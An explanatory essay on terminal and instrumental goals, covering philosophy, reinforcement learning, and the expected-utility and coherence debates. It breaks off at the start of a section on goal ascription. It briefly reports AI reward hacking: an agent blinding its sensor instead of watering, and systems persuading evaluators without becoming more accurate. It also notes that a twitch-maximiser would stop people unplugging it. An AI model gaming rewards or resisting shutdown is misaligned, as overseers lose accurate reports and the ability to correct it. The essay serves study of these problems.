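# Terminal goals: how an agent's final aims are ascribed, inferred and expressed in its effects on the world

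## What a terminal goal is

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is something the agent pursues only because doing so helps achieve something else. An agent here is any system that selects actions in response to what it observes, including people, animals and many machines. Philosophers have discussed the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals since antiquity as one between ends and means. Decision theorists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it, and some of them call terminal goals "final goals" or "ultimate goals".

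*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals. Its example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful, not because they love making it. So people would give up plastic without regret if a better material came along, whereas someone who likes good food does not stop liking it on learning that it leads to nothing further.

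### Following the reasons to their end

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume describes a man who is asked why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants that, he says being ill hurts. Asked why he minds pain, he has no answer. Exercise and health are instrumental goals for this man, and avoiding pain is a terminal one.

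Hume then has the man give another reason for wanting health. He needs it for his work, he works for money, and money buys him pleasure. So health can serve two terminal goals at once, avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. A goal can also be both terminal and useful. For example, the man might enjoy exercise for its own sake and also do it for his health.

According to the regress argument for a final end, a chain of aims, each pursued for the sake of the next, must stop somewhere. Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would run on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Hume likewise holds that there cannot be a "progress in infinitum", and that something must be desirable "on its own account".

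Readers have sometimes taken more from this argument than it proves. Aristotle goes on to speak of a single chief good, and several philosophers, including G. E. M. Anscombe and Peter Geach, accused him of wrongly inferring that there is one end at which every pursuit aims from the premise that every pursuit aims at some end. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives the parallel that all fathers have a child, but there is no child that all fathers have.

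Scholars still dispute whether Aristotle made the mistake. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, thinks he did not, and reads him as relying on two separate assumptions: that there is an end for whose sake we pursue all the others, and that there is at least one end we do not pursue for the sake of anything else. Together they entail a single final end. But the regress argument supports only the second, so anyone who claims there is a single end for everything has to argue for that separately.

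Vranas also points out a gap in the argument for even the modest conclusion. A chain of reasons can be finite and still have no last member, because it can form a circle. For example, someone might work in order to eat, eat in order to keep up his strength, and keep up his strength in order to work.

An agent with finitely many goals, none of which serve one another in a circle, has at least one goal that it does not pursue for the sake of another. Suppose instead that it has *n* goals and pursues each for the sake of another. If you start from any goal and keep moving to the one it serves, you reach a goal you have already passed after at most *n* moves, so some of the goals form a circle.

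Finiteness is a safe assumption for people and machines. Ruling out circles is harder, though most circles are not a problem here. If the man in the example also enjoys eating, his circle contains a terminal goal. The problem is a circle in which the agent wants nothing for its own sake, which seems odd but not contradictory. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, finds Aristotle's remark about empty desire plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives, but false on its face. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* goes further and treats the whole passage as advice that rational agents do better to organise their lives around a final end. On that reading, Aristotle was not trying to show that every agent must have one.

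The argument also doesn't show that the stopping point stays the same over time. It concerns the reasons an agent has at a given time, and the agent's chain of reasons may end somewhere else later. Aristotle himself remarks that the same man will identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

### What "for its own sake" does not imply

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* (2014) gives "intrinsic value" as another name for a terminal value. Treating the two as the same is common, but Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* that it conflates two questions. The first is whether we value a thing as an end or as a means to something else. The second is whether the thing has its value in itself, which makes the value intrinsic, or gets it from some other source, which makes it extrinsic.

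Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they do not want it merely as a means of keeping warm. They might list it among the things they have always wanted. Yet calling the coat valuable in itself would be absurd, since its value depends on cold weather, human bodies and what fur symbolises.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, disputes the example. He argues that a thing cannot be valuable as an end if its value derives from the value of something else, and that the coat's value plainly does, because part of it comes from keeping out the cold. He would classify such cases as sentimental value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree with Korsgaard that some things are valuable for their own sake without being intrinsically valuable, but reject her argument for this. They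 think the "source" of a thing's value could mean either the features that make it valuable or whatever makes those features count, such as our desires, and that Korsgaard conflates the two.

We can set aside most of this dispute for now, because it is about which things *are* valuable, and a terminal goal is something an agent pursues. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) describes a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is worth only what it can buy, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no value. Similarly, an AI system could have paperclips as its terminal goal, to use the stock example from the AI literature, without anyone having to think that paperclips are worth pursuing for their own sake.

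Langton points out that valuing something for the sake of something else is broader than valuing it as a means. Rudolph, for example, values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage rather than for its own sake, but he does not value it for its effects. A goal is instrumental only if the agent values it as a means.

A terminal goal need not be permanent, although the word "terminal" can also suggest a goal that the agent will never give up. A child can want a teddy bear for its own sake and later outgrow it, and the Alignment Forum entry describes human terminal values as often contradictory, inconsistent and changeable. Conversely, an instrumental goal can last a lifetime, as when a person wants money from youth to old age but only as a means to other things. The definition does not settle whether a capable agent would have reasons to protect its terminal goals against change.

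### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines terms that distinguish exactly between ends and means.

One of their examples, from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and these are the two *states*. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also go and recharge. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives the robot's action in each state. The robot earns 1 point for each can and 0 for recharging, and it loses 3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

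A *Markov decision process* is a model of this kind, made up of states, actions, points and the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the present state and action. An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, which here means one complete run of the robot.

*Reward* is the number of points for a single step, ignoring what follows. *Value* is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward. Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as letters, so the numbers here are assumed for illustration. Suppose that a step of searching brings in 2 cans on average and a step of waiting brings in half a can. On a low battery, a search runs the battery flat half the time, and the robot then finds nothing, loses 3 points and begins its next step recharged. The table compares the three actions on a low battery, assuming that the robot makes the best choice in every later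 step.

| Action on a low battery | Expected reward of this step | Expected total if one more step follows |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recharge | 0 | 2 |

If this is the robot's last step, recharging is pointless and the robot should wait. If one more step follows, recharging is the best of the three, because a robot with a full battery can go on to search safely and bring in 2 cans. Nothing about the charger has changed between the two cases. Its whole worth lies in what comes afterwards, just as the worth of exercise did for Hume's man, while a can in the bin counts whatever happens next. Reward corresponds to the end in this model. Value also takes in the means. (Strictly, value mixes the two. Waiting with one more step to come has a total of 1, half from the waiting itself and half from what follows.)

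In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call rewards "primary" and values "secondary", since without rewards there would be no values to estimate, but they add that agents choose actions by value. A competent agent may therefore spend much of its time on actions that bring no immediate reward, and someone who briefly watched a robot head for its charger could easily mistake charging for its final goal.

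Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an online encyclopedia entry, makes the same distinction in terms of cause and effect. One can judge terminal value at a single event, or from the history up to that event, and later events don't change the result. Instrumental value depends on the future, and instrumental values can't be meaningfully added up. For example, recharging is worth 2 to the robot and the search that follows is also worth 2, but the robot ends up with two cans, not four.

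Sutton and Barto propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a reward. They rightly call this a hypothesis, because whether numbers can represent an agent's preferences at all depends on conditions set out in decision theory's utility theorem.

### What the designer wants, what the training rewards, what the system learns

The robot's goal is its reward because the model defines it that way. In a real trained system, three things can differ from one another: the goal the designer has in mind, the reward the designer uses in training, and the goal, if any, that the system ends up with.

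A reward can fail to match the designer's intention. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Such a reward treats a means as an end, an error that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study in detail in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Other failures arise more from limits on what the designer can observe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without becoming more accurate.

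This is usually called goal misspecification, or reward hacking when the agent exploits the gap. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition from 2022, under which a training reward is "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the training reward but strictly lower on the true reward. The definition compares two reward functions and does not mention what any system has learned.

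A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that matches the intention, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to pursue a means instead of the intended end. Researchers had trained it to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests.

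A system's "terminal goal" is what the system itself pursues. The Alignment Forum entry says the term excludes the purpose its makers built it for, but also that designers will probably set the system's goal directly. That prediction has held up poorly, because designers who train a system by reward choose the reward but only partly control what the system learns from it. The entry's own remarks on evolution suggest the same problem. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced creatures who want friendship, status and love, and who mostly do not have spreading their genes as a goal.

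Even the phrase "learned goal", however, assumes that the system has a goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) mentions a cow detector, trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields, that may fail to recognise a cow standing on sand. The detector has come to rely on the grass, but it would be strange to call grass its goal. The coin agent may be a similar case. It may have been trying to reach a place, or it may only have picked up a habit of moving in one direction. The first question is therefore whether a system has a goal at all. If it does, the second is which goal it has, since several may fit everything the system has done so far. The third is what that goal implies about how the agent will act in new circumstances and what the world will look like if it succeeds.

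## How preferences over outcomes become a utility function

Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot came with its points already assigned, but people and most other systems whose goals we would like to know do not. An observer can hope to learn only that an agent prefers one thing to another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences are orderly in four particular ways, numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. This assignment is called a *utility function*, and it has become the standard way to describe what an agent ultimately wants. For example, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses an agent's utility function over outcomes to describe its final goals.

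### The axioms and the theorem

The agent's preferences are between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z. A single certain outcome also counts as a lottery. "X ≽ Y" means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. When X ≽ Y, the agent is indifferent between them if Y ≽ X also holds, and otherwise it strictly prefers X, written "X ≻ Y".

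| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, a gamble on X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |
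| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p above 0 |

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* illustrates the idea behind independence with a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip, with nothing else changed, makes the whole prospect better, whatever the other outcome is.

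Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent will accept no chance of them, however small. Even death doesn't seem to be such an outcome for people who drive across town to save ten pounds, since driving carries a small risk of death.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function u such that, for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). EU(X) is the *expected utility* of X, the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability that X gives outcome xᵢ. Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works with lotteries that have finitely many possible outcomes, which avoids some technical trouble.

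If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, but no function of any other form does. We can therefore choose the zero point and the unit freely, as we can when measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Predicting a new choice

Suppose someone prefers A, a month in Japan, to B, a week at the seaside, and prefers B to C, staying at home. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble on A and C, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

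We can use this number to predict choices she has never faced. Suppose she can choose between a coin toss that gives the seaside on heads and home on tails, and a gamble with a 40% chance of Japan and a 60% chance of home. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the gamble on Japan has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should take the gamble on Japan.

We can reach the same answer without mentioning utility, and the proof of the theorem works in much the same way. She is indifferent between the seaside and a 70% chance of Japan, so by independence she won't mind if we replace the seaside in the coin toss with that 70% chance. The toss then gives her a 35% chance of Japan and otherwise home, and a 40% chance is better. Any lottery over these three outcomes reduces to some chance of Japan and otherwise home, and that chance is its expected utility on this scale.

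If we multiply her utilities by 100 and subtract 20, Japan gets 80, the seaside 50 and home −20. The coin toss now scores 15 and the gamble on Japan 20, so the prediction is the same. But the seaside was worth 70% of Japan on the old scale and is worth 62.5% on the new one, so such percentages have no meaning. Ratios of differences do stay the same. On both scales, the step from home to the seaside is 7/3 as large as the step from the seaside to Japan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, remarks in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that it is meaningless to ask how much utility you scored in your life, since we could add a million to the total and leave everything else the same. We also can't compare the woman's 0.7 with somebody else's. It represents which risks she would take for what, not how much pleasure she would get.

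The theorem assigns a number to each complete outcome, which for the can-collecting robot means a complete run. The four axioms don't require that number to be a sum of points earned step by step, so Sutton and Barto's hypothesis about reward is a stronger claim than the theorem. Tarsney deliberately avoids relying on that hypothesis. He allows any utility function over final outcomes, whereas the theorems about AI and power in the reinforcement learning literature assume a discounted sum of rewards.

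### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. In most decisions the agent doesn't know these probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both them and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

Savage's agent chooses between *acts*, whose outcomes depend on the *state* of the world. Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. If she chooses the boat, she gets life on a boat, with no storm damage if it is seaworthy and with storm damage if it isn't. If she stays in her home town, she gets life as usual in either state.

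We can find out how likely someone thinks it is that a boat is seaworthy by offering her a prize and letting her choose what to bet it on. If she would rather bet on the boat being seaworthy than on a coin landing heads, and doesn't mind which side of the coin carries the prize, she treats "seaworthy" as more than 50% likely. If she would rather bet on getting at least one head in two tosses than on the boat, she treats "seaworthy" as less than 75% likely. With more tosses, we can narrow the range as far as we like. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has exactly one set of probabilities that fits all such choices, and a utility function that is fixed once we pick a unit and a zero point.

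Savage's axioms need to guarantee that the bets reveal only beliefs. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, trace two of the axioms to one informal idea, that an act is better overall if it does better however things turn out. Under the first axiom, states in which two acts lead to the same outcome don't affect the choice between them. Under the second, an agent that prefers one outcome to another prefers it in every state. The second axiom is awkward to apply to an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain, so we have to describe the outcome as "dry in the rain" rather than "has an umbrella".

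People break these axioms. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds red and black balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because red and black in the second urn would each have to be less than 50% likely.

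Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, even an act that gives "life on a boat, storm damage" when the boat is seaworthy. This is the Rectangular Field Assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* list later work that avoids or weakens this assumption. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu got essentially Savage's result while requiring only two acts that each lead to the same outcome in every state.

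The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, drawing on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes altogether. In Jeffrey's theory an agent has a probability and a desirability for each proposition, and "I live on a boat" is a proposition like any other. The desirability of X is the average desirability of the ways in which X could be true, weighted by how likely each is if X is true:

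des(X) = P(S₁ given X) × des(X and S₁) + P(S₂ given X) × des(X and S₂) + …

In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of a state can depend on what the agent does. For example, a boat may well be more likely to stay seaworthy if somebody lives on it and mends the leaks. Savage's theory can handle this only if we redefine the states. But Jeffrey's theory requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. Isaac Levi objected that these probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them.

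Jeffrey's theory also determines an agent's beliefs and desires less precisely. Suppose one agent thinks a coin is 50% likely to land heads, and gives heads a desirability of 1 and tails −1. Another thinks heads is 75% likely, and gives heads 2/3 and tails −2. For both, the toss as a whole has a desirability of 0, so they both prefer heads to the toss and the toss to tails. Beliefs and desires can always be adjusted together in this way without changing the preferences, unless desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Even a full list of an agent's preferences might therefore not separate what it wants from what it believes.

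### What the numbers describe

A utility function that fits an agent's preferences may describe something that motivates the agent, or only the pattern in its choices. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* takes the second, more modest view, that rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility and needn't have the concept.

In an example from Yudkowsky, Robert runs a hospital on a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his spending must fit some consistent price per life (leaving aside options too big for the budget), because otherwise he could move money from an expensive life to a cheaper one and save more. But Robert may never set a price on a life, because he finds the idea repugnant. Perhaps he keeps rearranging his spending until he can't find an improvement. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and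 refuses everything over $600,000, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

By assumption, Robert doesn't care about money at all. It still has a steady exchange rate with lives because he can spend it to save them. Someone who inferred his trade-offs from the hospital's accounts would find a fixed ratio of dollars to lives, but couldn't tell from the ratio alone which of the two was his terminal goal.

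Realists hold that the probabilities and utilities correspond to something in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that Savage's theorem leaves room for other formulas that might match an agent's psychology better, but suggests that the best explanation of the preferences is that the agent has roughly those beliefs and desires. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses a problem Lyle Zynda raised in 2000. Whenever an agent's preferences fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities, they also fit some other formula with degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. For example, if we replace every probability with its square and weight each utility by the square root of that new degree of belief, every choice stays the same. We can't tell from the preferences whether the second formula describes a different psychology or the same one in different notation.

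Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that representation theorems can't serve as the foundation of decision theory, whether the theory is meant to describe how people choose or how they should choose. That seems right if the aim is to explain choices, but the "as if" reading is usually enough to predict them, as long as the preferences don't change. Predicting whether and how preferences will change requires knowing what produces them.

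According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, though some still defend the view, at least for use in economics, that it is only a disposition to choose.

### Money pumps

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that researchers often model an agent's preferences with a utility or reward function, and they cite "coherence theorems" by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage as the justification. These theorems provide a utility function for an agent that satisfies their axioms, but they give no reason to think that any particular system does. One can test whether a given language model satisfies them. A separate, general argument for expecting capable agents to satisfy the axioms is that agents that violate them can lose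 things they value and get nothing in return.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You are about to hand him a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. You offer to replace it with pineapple for one cent. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
2. You offer to replace the pineapple with onion for nothing, and he accepts.
3. You offer to replace the onion with mushroom for nothing, and he accepts again.

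He now has the slice he started with and one cent less. You can repeat this until he runs out of cents, which is why philosophers call it a *money pump*. His strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another strategy, refusing every offer, would have left him better off by his own preferences. No utility function fits those preferences either, since onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion.

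Agents that violate independence can be money-pumped too. The French economist Maurice Allais noticed a pair of choices that people tend to make, given here in Yudkowsky's slightly adapted version. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B), but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

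To turn someone with these preferences into a money pump, Yudkowsky uses a switch with two settings, A and B. The switch starts at A, and he will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets gamble 1A or 1B, whichever the switch is set to. Before the toss this amounts to a choice between 2A and 2B, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is now between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back to A. If it lands heads, the player has paid the first cent for nothing.

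Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, do the same for people who dislike Ellsberg's second urn. Earlier arguments worked backwards from the last choice to the first, and had to assume that a rational agent expects to choose rationally even after it has made an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't need that assumption.

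Continuity is harder to defend in this way. An agent might refuse to accept any chance of some disaster, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be foolish, but each penny reduces the agent's risk, so it suffers no certain loss. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for the other three axioms but not for this one.

Conversely, satisfying Savage's axioms doesn't always protect an agent from dominated choices. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, both from 2026, describe the problem, which depends on infinity. The axioms allow an event of positive probability to consist of infinitely many cases that each have probability zero. If an act is improved by 1 unit of utility in case 1, half a unit in case 2, a third in case 3, and so on, the new act is better in every case. But the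 first thousand cases together have probability zero, and the improvement in each of the rest is less than a thousandth of a unit, so the expected gain is less than a thousandth. The same reasoning shows that it is less than a millionth, or any other positive amount, so the expected gain is zero and the agent is indifferent between the two acts. This doesn't happen with finitely many outcomes, so it is no great threat to the practical argument, but it does show that maximising expected utility and avoiding dominated choices are not exactly the same thing.

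### Agents that cannot compare everything

Yudkowsky argues that many related results support the conclusion that agents that don't visibly work against their own goals will look as if they have probabilities and a utility function. Tarsney doubts that this gives us a reason to expect AI agents to maximise expected utility, and cites criticisms by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

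Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a man has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album. If he were indifferent, as people are between two ten-dollar notes, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer it. But he may well still have no preference, in which case he has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with preferential gaps has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

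A money pump for this man would take two trades. He starts with the egg and a dollar. You offer him the album in exchange for both, and since he has no preference between them and the album, he may accept. Then you offer him the egg alone for the album. Again he has no preference and may accept, which would leave him a dollar worse off. But his preferences don't require him to make either trade. Thornley suggests that he never choose an option worse than one he has already turned down. If he follows this rule, he will refuse the second trade and keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar he gave up.

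Thornley shows that such a rule won't force an agent to act against its own preferences, provided the agent can see which offers are coming. Suppose it turns down A to choose later between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving it with C, which it likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A rather than give it up for two worse options.

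Gustafsson replies that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the agent, not on past offers. If so, the man with the album can't appeal to the dollar he gave up earlier, and taking the egg alone would be rational at that point. He would have to refuse the first trade to avoid ending up a dollar short, and Gustafsson uses this to build a stronger money pump.

Much of the dispute is about whether an agent's past should affect its present choices, and the same question arises for the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from 2026, argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable. Yudkowsky's player, for instance, could decide at the start to set the switch to B and leave it there, even after the coin lands tails. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it. The expected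 utility maximisers in Tarsney's model cannot choose resolutely, because they rank their current options without regard to their past choices.

Thornley replies that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and perhaps a rational agent should ignore offers that are no longer available. But a forecast about AI systems depends on the premise that they *will* ignore those offers, which is easy to doubt because remembering them takes little effort and prevents the loss. Thornley seems right on this point. Many philosophers also don't think rationality requires completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most decision theorists, however, follow Jeffrey in requiring an agent's preferences to be "coherently extendible", meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

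Thornley also claims that there are no coherence theorems, which annoyed a number of people. He means theorems on which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, does mention them, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term more loosely, for any theorem on which an agent must look consistent in some way or else incur some penalty. Many theorems fit that description, so this part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

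Another reply is that an agent with Thornley's rule will come to look as if its preferences were complete. Once the man has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, he treats the album as better than the egg alone. But if you had offered him the album or the egg alone at the start, he might have taken the egg. His choice between the two depends on what happened before, so no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits him.

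### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

Bales asks how much an AI system would gain from being immune to money pumps. A pump harms an agent only if someone operates it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and having the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation works differently. Fraudsters lie, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and a perfect utility function doesn't protect against either.

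Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into something else, and no agent has enough computation to work out the best option over a detailed model of the world. Bales points to company boards, which face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has the same circular preferences as the man with the pizza, yet companies seem to survive this.

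Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful AI went round in circles too subtly for it to notice, we wouldn't notice either, so we might as well model it as coherent. That is a fair point about what people could exploit, but we still wouldn't know what the system would do in situations where the circles mattered.

The argument survives as a claim that agents face some pressure towards maximising expected utility. Grace (2021) defends one version in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Bales allows that exploitability probably pushes AI systems some way in this direction, mostly in situations that they meet often and where others could exploit them. Nobody knows how far it pushes them.

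### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has an objection that would stand even if every capable agent satisfied the axioms. He argues that any agent can be described as maximising expected utility. For any policy, we can define a utility function over complete histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does from beginning to end. The function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy would pick, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility.

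Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to histories in which the robot twitches throughout and 0 to all others, the robot maximises it perfectly. The man with the pizza can also have a utility function, which ranks the history in which he pays a cent to end up back where he started above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

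The trick depends on counting whole histories as outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) instead uses a setting in which the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. In this setting, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state.

When the twitching robot is in a room with a lamp that is off and a button that would turn it on, it twitches and the lamp stays off. If it maximises a utility function over the lamp's final states, "off" must be worth at least as much to it as "on". When the lamp starts on and the button would turn it off, the robot twitches again and the lamp stays on, so "on" must be worth at least as much as "off". The function must therefore give both states the same value. The robot still counts as a maximiser, but the theorem adds little to what we would have said without it, which is that the lamp doesn't matter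 to the robot.

Other behaviour doesn't fit at all. Imagine a robot that presses the button in both rooms, although each press uses up battery charge that it would rather keep. In the first room it prefers "on, low battery" to "off, full battery", or is at least indifferent. In the second it likes "off, low battery" at least as much as "on, full battery". Since it prefers a full battery to a low one, we get

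u(on, full) > u(on, low) ≥ u(off, full) > u(off, low) ≥ u(on, full),

so "on, full" would have to be worth more than itself. With outcomes restricted to the lamp and the battery, the theorem has something to rule out.

Someone could always defend this robot's choices by saying that it likes pressing buttons. Yudkowsky considers a similar defence of Allais's choices, that people value the feeling of being certain to win. He grants that they might, but thinks it strange to care more about a minute's comfort than about the millions at stake. Deciding what counts as an outcome therefore requires a substantive claim about the agent, which the axioms don't provide.

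*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. His critics have proposed training as one such connection. Developers usually reward AI systems for results, so a system that runs around in circles scores badly, and training should remove a preference for circular histories. Shah doesn't deny that there are good reasons to expect AI systems with goals, but he argues that this expectation rests on reasons like this one, about how people build AI, and not on what follows from the axioms.

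But restricting outcomes to final states excludes too much. A person may want to keep a promise, or to win at chess without cheating, and both goals depend on more than the final state. So some histories have to count as outcomes, and we need another way to exclude the gerrymandered functions. Bales suggests that we might expect capable agents to have fairly simple utility functions.

Simplicity helps less than one might hope with Shah's twitching robot, because "twitch as much as possible" is a very simple goal. But the robot doesn't have that goal. An agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its power supply, and would stop people from unplugging it if it knew how. Shah's robot just twitches until someone unplugs it, so to describe it as a maximiser we have to assign the highest utility to the history in which it is unplugged.

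## When a system can be said to have a goal

Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function but does nothing to keep itself twitching, so a system needs more than a fitting utility function to have a goal. Philosophers and engineers have proposed further criteria: feedback from a target, behaviour that we can predict by assuming a goal, a representation of the goal inside the system, a readiness to act differently if actions had different consequences, and a tendency to reach the same result despite disturbances.

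We can apply these five accounts to six cases: a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat, a moth circling a lamp, a chess program, a company, and a language model (an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) asked to fix a software bug.

### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

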